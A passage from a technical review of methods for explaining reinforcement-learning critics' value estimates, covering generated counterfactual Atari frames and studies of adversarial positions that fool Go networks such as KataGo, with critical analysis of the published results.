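where y is the target estimate and λ sets how much reaching it matters. Suppose a critic computes 7x, x is 0 in the actual state, the target is 5, and d is the squared distance. The minimum is at x = 0.59 when λ is 0.1, which gives an estimate of 4.2, and at x = 0.70 when λ is 1, which gives 4.9. The search stops short of the target in both cases, so the researcher has to check the estimate it reached. The loss also contains nothing about realism, and Gajcin and Dusparic warn that it can produce unrealistic states.

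### When the nearest change is unrealistic

Suppose a critic computes V̂ = 7x₁ and ignores x₂, but x₁ and x₂ are equal in every real state, as progress and the timer were in the running game. Starting from (0, 0), raising the estimate by 5 requires raising x₁ by 5/7, or about 0.71. The smallest change that does this gives (0.71, 0), but no real state has those values. The nearest realistic state with the higher estimate is (0.71, 0.71), which makes x₂ appear to matter even though it does not affect the estimate.

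The table compares this critic with three others that give the same estimates on all real states.

| Critic | Nearest change | Nearest realistic change |
|---|---|---|
| 7x₁ | (0.71, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 7x₂ | (0, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 3.5x₁ + 3.5x₂ | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 107x₁ − 100x₂ | (0.025, −0.023) | (0.71, 0.71) |

The realistic search can't distinguish the four critics, which is the same problem conditional removal had with the road signs. The unrestricted search correctly identifies what drives the first three critics' value estimates. For the fourth, it finds a change too small for anyone to notice, like the faint speckle in the first section.

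Treating realism as a matter of degree doesn't remove the conflict. If the search for the first critic minimizes x₁² + x₂² + ρ(x₁ − x₂)², x₁ still rises by 0.71, while x₂ rises by 0.36 when ρ is 1 and by 0.64 when ρ is 9. How much the ignored feature changes therefore depends on ρ, a weight the researcher chose.

Undoing the realistic counterfactual's changes one at a time is more useful. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a method for classifiers, growing spheres, that similarly resets features to their original values to keep the explanation short. For the first critic, resetting x₂ leaves the estimate at 5 and resetting x₁ returns it to 0, so the change in x₁ is responsible for the higher estimate. For the fourth, the same two resets give estimates of 76 and −71, a sign that the critic behaves erratically outside the real states. The resets also produce states outside the real ones, but they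 test only features that the search has already changed.

### Frames that change an agent's action

Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, introduced a method for generating counterfactual frames. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) developed it further in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. The frames are meant to make the agent choose a different action a′, not to change its value estimate. The agents are actor-critic networks whose last layer turns a vector z of 256 activations into action probabilities and a value estimate. The method uses only the probabilities, but the researchers wrote in both papers that they would like to apply similar ideas to the value function.

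An encoder compresses the frame into 16 numbers, E(s). A second network, the discriminator, is trained to predict the agent's action probabilities from E(s), while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. This removes most of the information about the action from E(s). A generator then redraws the frame from E(s) and the action probabilities. Because E(s) provides little information about the action, the generator learns to use the probabilities, and changing them changes the picture.

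Those probabilities have to be ones the agent might plausibly produce. Olson and colleagues therefore train another network, a Wasserstein autoencoder, to compress z into 128 numbers, z_w, and to restore it. Moving through this smaller space is less likely to reach activations that correspond to no real frame. The search starts from the actual state's point in the space, z₀, and minimizes

‖z_w − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(a′))

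where π(a′) is the probability of the new action at z_w. The generator draws the frame from E(s) and the probabilities at the point the search reached.

The second term keeps falling after a′ has become the most probable action. It drops by 3.9 as the probability of a′ rises from 0.5 to 0.99, so the search continues as long as the squared distance grows by less than the second term falls. The result may therefore contain more change than was needed to switch the action.

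In a Space Invaders example, removing one enemy changed the agent's action from moving left and shooting to moving right. In Q\*bert, where the player changes the colour of squares by landing on them, the agent would have jumped up and left if it had already visited the square to its upper right. In Crazy Climber, it would have climbed if no enemy had been above it. One generated Seaquest frame contained two submarines, which never happens in the game.

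Thirty people without machine learning expertise rated the realism of Space Invaders frames from 1 to 6. Real frames averaged 4.97, generated ones 4.00, and frames from a simplified version of the method 1.93. The difference between real and generated frames was not statistically significant, but with a gap of almost a full point, that is weak evidence that they look equally real. In the 2019 study, 15 people rated their understanding of the agent higher after seeing the counterfactual frames, 8 rated it lower and 7 rated it the same.

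The 2021 study used a more objective task. Sixty new participants watched two Space Invaders agents with similar scores and tried to identify the flawed one, which could not see its own ship. Half then saw generated counterfactuals. The other half saw real frames in which the agent had taken a different action, chosen because the agent's activations were most similar. The table converts some of the published percentages into numbers of people.

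| Frames shown | Found the flawed agent before | Found it after | Named the flaw after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Nearest real frames | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

The real frames were often very different from the original, even though they came from 25 million steps of play. Some had many more or fewer enemies, and participants reported being confused. The paper states at one point that both kinds of frame significantly improved identification, but its own counts contradict this for the real frames.

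This task had a known answer because the flawed agent's network could not see the ship. The frames generated for that agent never moved the ship, so they correctly left an unused feature unchanged. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because Olson and colleagues had strengthened the adversarial training for the flawed agent to make its changes more visible. The task also tested an explanation of actions rather than value estimates, and it did not include an unused feature known to rise and fall with a used one.

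### Adapting the generator to value estimates

The search would be easy to adapt. The last layer computes V̂ from z, so the action term could become λ[V̂ − y]². The generator would then take a value estimate instead of the action probabilities.

The adversarial training would cause more difficulty. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the discriminator could predict V̂ from either feature, so the encoder would have to remove both from E(s). For a target estimate of 5, the generator would draw x₁ and x₂ both at 0.71, because every training example with that estimate has those values. In Breakout, the number of bricks and the displayed score might likewise change together, and the generated frame would not show which one the critic uses.

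Researchers also have to run the critic on the generated frame. The search finds activations with the target estimate, but the generator receives only E(s) and that target, so the critic may give the frame a different estimate. Olson and colleagues' agents take four successive frames as input and their generator produces one, so researchers would have to make the other three consistent with it. The generator also sometimes omits small objects such as shots, and a missing enemy shot could raise the estimate by itself.

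In an example from *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a Ms. Pac-Man frame generated with Olson and colleagues' method to change the action from "move right" to "move left" doesn't contain Ms. Pac-Man at all. A later method, GANterfactual-RL, produced a frame where she is at least partly visible. According to Gajcin and Dusparic, GANterfactual-RL treats the frames for each action as a separate class of images and learns to translate between classes. A version for value estimates would need classes based on ranges of value, such as "below 2" and "above 4", and its generator would learn every typical difference between them, whether or not the critic uses it.

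### Frames with high and low Q-values

In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) generated game frames to target estimates of future reward. They first optimized pixels directly, but the images looked nothing like the games. They then trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses frames into points that roughly follow a normal distribution and reconstructs frames from those points. The training gives more weight to regions that are salient to the agent, so that the ball in Pong is not lost. It also penalizes differences between the agent's outputs on the real and reconstructed frames.

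To test the drawings, they let agents play while seeing only redrawn frames. The table shows average scores over 20 runs.

| Game | Real frames | Ordinary autoencoder | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 14 | −8 | 14 |
| Atlantis | 108 | 95 | 109 |
| Q\*bert | 64 | 26 | 31 |

The Q\*bert agent lost half its score, so an extreme Q-value on a generated Q\*bert frame may be due to the drawing.

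With the networks fixed, the search adjusts a point x in the compressed space to optimize a target function of the Q-values q₁, …, qₘ, plus a term that keeps x near the normal distribution. The main targets are:

- T⁻(q) = Σ qᵢe^(βqᵢ) / Σ e^(βqᵢ), an average weighted towards the largest Q-value. Minimizing it gives states in which even the best action looks poor.
- T⁺(q) = −T⁻(−q), an average weighted towards the smallest Q-value. Maximizing it gives states in which even the worst action looks good.
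- T±(q) = T⁻(q) − T⁺(q), roughly the gap between the best and worst actions. Maximizing it gives states in which the choice matters.
- S⁺(q) = Σ qᵢ, which is proportional to the expected return if the next action is random.

A Q-learning agent's estimate of a state's value is its largest Q-value, so minimizing T⁻ comes closest to lowering the value estimate. Maximizing T⁺ does not always raise it, because T⁺ is higher for a state with Q-values of 6 and 6 than for one with 9 and 1, although the second has the higher state value. S⁺ is the number of actions times the quantity that the value stream of a dueling network represents. T± concerns how the actions compare.

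Even T⁻ is only an approximation. With β = 1, it is 4.93 for Q-values of 5 and 1, and 4.86 for Q-values of 5 and 2. The search is meant to lower this target, which here falls even though the best action's value stays the same and the other action's value rises. A larger β makes this effect smaller.

### What the generated frames revealed

Rupprecht and colleagues applied the method to 50 Atari games. In Seaquest, minimizing T⁻ produced scenes just before the game was lost. Maximizing the Q-value of a single action produced many frames with the oxygen nearly gone, whichever action they chose. They concluded that the agent had not learned to surface, and confirmed in further games that it mostly died of suffocation.

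Those games support the conclusion about behaviour, but the frames are weaker evidence about the value estimate. An agent that never surfaces spends much of its time with little oxygen, so low-oxygen frames would be common in the generator's training data and might appear whatever the target. Counting them among randomly drawn samples would have provided a baseline. The estimates may also be correct until the oxygen is very low, because with a discount factor of 0.95, a reward 60 steps away counts for only about 5 per cent of its size.

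They also trained a driving agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed only when it was safe. Frames generated to have low expected returns showed traffic lights, other cars and junctions, but never an imminent collision with a person. The researchers suspected that the agent did not recognize this danger. When they moved it to a simulator with distracted pedestrians, it ran people over.

Here too, the missing frames could instead be due to the generator. It learned from the agent's own experience, which may have included few near-collisions with pedestrians, so it might have been unable to draw one even if the critic would have given it a very low value. It is also unclear which output the search lowered, because the driving agent used an actor-critic algorithm without Q-values, and the paper doesn't specify what replaced them in T⁻. If the search lowered the actor's logits, low values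 would not imply a low return. Placing a pedestrian in front of the car and reading V̂ would have tested the critic directly.

The generator does produce new scenes, since 73 per cent of its samples from the driving simulator differed from the closest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels. But no term in the objective keeps a sample near a particular frame, so these are extreme states rather than counterfactual ones. To get a value counterfactual, a researcher could start the search at the compressed form of s, replace T with [V̂ − y]², and add a penalty for distance from s. Because the generator favours scenes like those in its training data, the search would still tend to change features that drive the value estimate together with features that only correlate with them.

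Unlike a frame rendered from an edited game, a generated frame has no corresponding game state, so a researcher has to rebuild the scene in the game before checking the new value estimate against an actual return.

### Reachability and other requirements

Gajcin and Dusparic adapt seven requirements for counterfactuals from supervised learning to reinforcement learning. They list actions, plans and policies as things to explain, but not value estimates. The last column of the table describes how each requirement applies when a researcher wants to know what a value estimate depends on.

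| Requirement | Meaning | For a value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The output changes as requested | Essential, with δ as the threshold |
| Proximity | The two states are similar, and close in time | Similarity matters, closeness in time usually doesn't |
| Sparsity | Few features change | Useful, since each changed feature might be the driver |
| Closeness to the data | The state is realistic | Excludes speckles, but keeps correlates tied to drivers |
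| Causality | Features change together as the game's rules require | Has the same drawback |
| Actionability | Features that nobody can change stay fixed | Needed only for advice |
| Recourse | A sequence of actions leads to the new state | Needed only for advice |

Recourse and closeness in time both depend on *reachability*, which is how easily play can get from the actual state to the new one. Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate it with a chess position generated to show when a certain move would be best. The position resembles the original, but no sequence of legal moves leads to it, so a player can't use it as advice.

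Advising an agent and diagnosing its critic call for different states. In the running game, a runner on square 3 has a value of 0.53. The nearest reachable state with a value of at least 0.90 is square 8, five steps later, when the timer also reads 8. Heading for that state is sound advice for the runner, but the state can't distinguish the progress critic from the timer critic. Square 3 with the timer at 8 does distinguish them, but the runner can't reach it. Similarly, putting a captured rook back on its square is a natural way to measure what the rook adds to V̂, although the rules don't allow it.

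Reachability matters when the question is about the course of a game. If an estimate has just dropped sharply, a player may want to know which earlier move would have prevented the drop. Gajcin and Dusparic distinguish such explanations of the past from *prefactual* ones, which describe how a change from the present state could lead to a different result. They also recommend accounting for chance, because a path to a better state is of little use if it seldom works.

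### Methods from 2025 and 2026

A search of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no method that generates a nearby, realistic state to change a critic's value estimate. Counterfactual states are uncommon even for explaining actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* counts only five methods that use them.

Recent work has mainly made counterfactuals easier to reach or more useful to people. *RACCER* (2023) searches for states that are only a few actions away from the current one and that reliably lead to the desired result. In a user study, its explanations helped people predict an agent's behaviour better than GANterfactual-RL's did. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes three variants, one of which goes back several steps and changes the agent's earlier actions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*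 (2025) generates an earlier state from which the agent would have chosen the action the user expected. These three papers all target the agent's action. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for alternative actions, instead of alternative states, that would have led to a better outcome.

The closest method with a numerical target explains rewards rather than value estimates. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) compare two sequences of actions that start from the same state but receive different average rewards from a learned reward function. They chose sequences because editing a single state may produce one that no actions could reach. A counterfactual scores higher when its average reward differs more in either direction, but the score's measure of realism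 also favours counterfactuals with higher rewards. Before rescaling and with equal weights, these two terms add 4 points for a counterfactual whose average reward is 2 higher and nothing for one whose average reward is 2 lower. Unless this bias were corrected, a version adapted to value estimates would seldom show what makes a state worse.

Naderi and colleagues note that counterfactual work in reinforcement learning has focused mainly on the policy. In their Crafter experiments, they measured changes in V̂, but they edited the game state by hand and so could test only the features they had thought of.

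## Go positions where the value estimate goes wrong

A generated Atari frame may show a scene that the game could never produce, and even with an edited game state, a researcher has to play the game out from it many times to measure its true value. Researchers can check value estimates more directly in board games. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) notes that a strong engine can evaluate any chess position. In Go, an expert can sometimes also prove who wins by working through the possible replies.

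Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

With perfect play from both sides, a Go position is normally either won or lost. A network trained by self-play instead estimates the chance of winning against a copy of itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a board built so that Black can always win by connecting two of its groups whenever White threatens to separate them. KataGo, a superhuman open-source program, lost 40 per cent of the games as Black when it played both sides from this position. An estimate of 60 per cent for Black would therefore be correct for KataGo's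 own play, although Black's chance of winning with perfect play is 100 per cent.

### Four possible results

Suppose a researcher changes a position slightly, establishes the true value before and after, and runs the network on both versions.

| | Estimate stays the same | Estimate changes |
|---|---|---|
| **True value stays the same** | The network correctly ignores the change, at least in this position | The estimate depends on something that doesn't matter here |
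| **True value changes** | The estimate misses something that decides the game here | The estimate depends on something in the change, perhaps only a correlate of what matters |

The network's two outputs are enough to show whether its estimate depends on the change, but the verified values are needed to tell whether it should. If the true value is the same in both positions but the estimates are 0.9 and 0.2, at least one estimate is off by 0.35 or more.

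If changing a feature of a position leaves the value estimate the same, that is weaker evidence about what influences the estimate than if the estimate had changed. The network may still respond to the feature in other positions, or two effects of the change may cancel out.

### Adding stones that do not matter

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) searched for failures in the top right of the table. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two "meaningless" stones. To add one stone, they inserted a stone and a pass into the record, so the same player was still to move. To add two, they inserted one black stone and one white stone. Each added stone had to lie in territory one side already firmly controlled, where an extra stone usually wastes a turn.

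The researchers then used KataGo as an examiner to check that the altered position was equivalent to the original. KataGo ran a search of 800 simulations, each of which follows a line of play and evaluates the position it reaches. Its estimated win probability for the altered position had to be within 0.1 of that for the original, and if the alteration involved two stones, each one also had to pass this test separately. Since KataGo could misjudge the altered position too, the researchers also had it evaluate the position after the best move from the original game, and used that result if it was better for the player to move.

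Lan and colleagues attacked the value estimate and the choice of move separately. With E for the examiner's evaluation, s for the original position and s′ for the altered one, an attack on the value estimate succeeds if

|V̂(s) − E(s)| ≤ 0.15 and |V̂(s′) − E(s′)| ≥ η

where η is 0.5 or 0.7. This guarantees a smaller change in V̂ than it may seem to. The original estimate may already be off by 0.15, and the examiner's two evaluations may differ by 0.1, so with η = 0.5 the network's estimate need only have moved by 0.25. With η = 0.7 it must have moved by at least 0.45.

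An attack on the move succeeds if the network's preferred move in s′ lowers the examiner's win probability by at least η, while the move it preferred in s would still be good. This test doesn't use the network's value estimate.

The researchers tested the networks of KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI, without search, on 99 games played by AlphaGo programs and human professionals. The table gives the percentage of games in which they found at least one successful alteration with up to two stones.

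| Program | Value estimate, η = 0.5 | Value estimate, η = 0.7 | Move, η = 0.5 | Move, η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100 | 94 | 92 | 82 |
| Leela Zero | 98 | 84 | 97 | 93 |
| ELF OpenGo | 100 | 87 | 97 | 88 |
| CGI | 100 | 100 | 96 | 89 |

A game counted toward these percentages if even one of its altered positions fooled the network. Each game had about 600,000 altered positions on average, so the percentages don't mean that a random wasted stone usually fools the network. For the value estimate at η = 0.5, the attack ran KataGo's network about 6,000 times per game, but CGI's only 40 times.

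Lan and colleagues conclude that a program's move is generally harder to attack than its value estimate. That holds for KataGo and CGI, but at η = 0.7 Leela Zero's move was easier to attack than its value estimate, and ELF OpenGo's results were almost equal. KataGo beats Leela Zero in more than 99 per cent of games, and its moves were harder to attack than Leela Zero's, but its value estimate was easier to attack. A program's playing strength is therefore a poor guide to the reliability of its value estimate.

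Search made both attacks harder. In 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games, with η = 0.5, both attacks succeeded in every game against KataGo's network alone. When KataGo searched with 50 simulations per move, they changed the value estimate in 11 games and the move in 13. The paper's abstract gives 58 per cent as the rate for losing moves, but its results give 58 per cent for the value estimate and 68 per cent for moves.

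### Whether the added stone is the driver

The examiner relies on the same kind of network as the programs under test, so its judgement of equivalence isn't fully independent. Lan and colleagues therefore showed 100 random examples to three amateur players. The players quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 per cent of the examples, and agreed about the rest after discussion. They could recognize every wrong move made by a network alone, but only 70 per cent of the wrong moves made by programs that searched.

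A second difficulty is that these networks, like AlphaZero, usually take in the preceding positions, so adding a stone also changes the history. Wang and colleagues object that the altered history makes the program appear to have just chosen a poor move. In the one-stone version, a player also appears to have passed mid-game. A changed estimate shows that V̂ depends on something in the altered input, but this could be the history rather than the stone.

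Lan and colleagues' results suggest that the move history matters, at least for choosing moves. They noticed that the networks relied heavily on the latest move, so they averaged KataGo's move probabilities over the actual history and a reordered one. This lowered the success rate of the one-stone attack from 84 to 58 per cent, and that of the two-stone attack from 100 to 89 per cent. They did not report the same test for the value estimate. Running the critic on the same final board with the extra stone placed earlier in the history would separate the two explanations.

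### Circular groups

Wang and colleagues looked for failures by training another program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early under a scoring rule that computers use. In 250 games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent after its final move, but KataGo won only 1.2 per cent of the games. Lan and colleagues object that KataGo would have won under ordinary human scoring, where players first remove stones that cannot escape capture. The estimate was wrong for the rules KataGo was set to use, but the example gives little evidence of how well KataGo understands Go positions.

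After the researchers blocked early passing, a second adversary found a more serious weakness. It places a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that connect into a ring, and the adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. If KataGo doesn't react in time, the adversary captures the whole ring and wins. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 *visits* per move (a measure of search), a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary itself loses to amateurs.

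In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo's win estimate passed 90 per cent before move 10. The adversary began the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring with a move a beginner might find, and would have won by a huge margin. After move 189 the ring was lost, although play continued for another 109 moves.

In games like this, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was typically over 99 per cent for most of the game and collapsed late, often just one move before the capture. In some games it swung wildly before collapsing. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

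Most of the early estimates are right about the position, because KataGo was winning under perfect play until the decisive mistake. Its network has learned to predict games against itself, not against an opponent trained to exploit it. The clear errors (bottom left of the table) come between the decisive mistake and the collapse of the estimate, when the true value has changed from a win to a loss but V̂ remains high.

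Even when the adversary can capture the ring, KataGo's value estimate could be partly right about self-play, if a copy of KataGo in the adversary's place also failed to find the capture. Running many self-play games from such a position would show how much of the error remains when the estimate is compared with self-play results.

### What the network misjudges

Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring itself affects the estimate by making pairs of positions that differ by one or two stones. In one pair, swapping the colours of two neighbouring stones closes or breaks the ring but doesn't change the score, the best moves, the liberties of any group or which groups can survive. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards "dramatically differently". Lan and colleagues found the same kind of failure, but with a less specific change.

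The pair proves that the estimate depends on something about those two stones that should not matter. The closed ring is the obvious candidate, and similar results in a real game position support it, but it may not be the exact feature. After studying games that the adversary lost, the researchers suspected that KataGo also treats a ring with one stone missing as closed.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggests that the network counts the ring's liberties more than once. To judge a long group, a network has to pass information from stone to stone. Around a ring, the information can return to where it started and be counted again as new. After two circuits, the network might count 12 liberties for a ring that has 6, and so judge it very safe. This fits the pair, because closing the ring opens a new route for the information without adding any liberties. But KataGo also receives liberty counts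 directly as input, so the hypothesis needs an explanation of why those counts don't correct the error.

The pair fits other explanations equally well. A group with two separate enclosed spaces is safe from capture, so the network might treat any closed ring as having secure space inside. A researcher could test the two explanations by adding liberties one at a time outside a closed ring and outside a broken one. If the network counts liberties repeatedly, each added liberty should have a larger effect on the closed ring. If it treats every closed ring as safe, they should have little effect there. As with AlphaZero's tanh, the researcher should measure the effect before the network converts its output to a probability.

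Wang and colleagues also found that closing the ring changed the activations of two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26 across the whole board, with no comparable change in earlier layers. The same channels differed between the original KataGo and a version trained on circular positions. These channels no longer stood out when the researchers moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, so they do not react to just any small change.

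This suggests where to look for the mechanism, but like a successful concept probe, it isn't evidence that the channels cause the error, because the researchers did not change the activations. They say the problem may start earlier.

### How much search repairs

An expert on the team chose ten positions from games that KataGo lost. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win. The team then recorded whether KataGo ranked a winning move first after different amounts of search.

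| Visits | 1,600 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions with a winning move ranked first | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

The table measures moves rather than value estimates. More search helps when it reaches positions where the capture is close enough for the network to detect, and those evaluations then outweigh the mistaken ones. The network's output for the current position stays the same.

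An adversary trained against an opponent that searches more sets deeper traps. One such adversary won 72 per cent of 50 games against KataGo using 10 million visits per move. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits. KataGo chose a losing move in all five, even with 1 billion visits.

Deeper search therefore does not always reliably establish the true value. A search that uses the same network may repeat the network's mistake, and the examiner in Lan and colleagues' tests used only 800 simulations. For circular groups, the expert's analysis of how the ring can be captured is the better standard, and playing the game on until the capture confirms it.

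### Defences and the cause of the error

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. In the comments on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, a post about the results, an experienced Go player reports that current neural Go programs make the same large errors in the same final positions. On this account, the adversary wins less often against the other programs because it has memorized how KataGo in particular plays while the ring is forming, not because they evaluate rings better.

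Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, from circular positions chosen by hand.
- Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary against each other in nine alternating rounds.
- They trained a new program with a *vision transformer*, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network builds its view of the board from small neighbourhoods.

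The first two defences worked well against attacks the program had already encountered. The table shows how often a newly trained circular attack won.

| Defence | Wins against 4,096 visits (%) | Wins against 65,536 visits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 75 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of training | 59 | 42 |
| Vision transformer | not reported | 78 |

The new attacks varied the size of the ring, its location or the stones inside it. People found the variants about equally easy to handle, but the defended programs did not. This suggests that training taught the networks to recognize particular kinds of ring rather than to judge circular groups in general. But win rates are indirect evidence about V̂, because they also depend on the moves and the search. Running each defended network on pairs of positions from every attack, one with the ring closed and one with it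 broken, would show which errors in the value estimate remain.

The third defence, a vision transformer, tested an explanation proposed by KataGo's developer, that convolutional networks learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe and that this method fails on large groups. The transformer also misjudged circular positions, even on 11 × 11 boards, so convolution can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only opponents with the same weaknesses may rarely encounter a captured ring, so it may never learn to correct its estimate. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem. They also cite a network combining convolution with a transformer, which was more robust on a set of circular positions but still vulnerable.

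A search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that traces the error to a particular computation inside a Go network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* mentions an analysis of Leela Zero with the logit lens, which reads a hidden layer as if it were the last one, but says the analysis only measured how far outputs diverge. A more direct test would use the method described earlier for chess to copy the activations of the layer 26 channels from the run on the board with the broken ring into the run on the board with the closed ring. The resulting change in V̂ would show how much of the ring's effect those channels carry.
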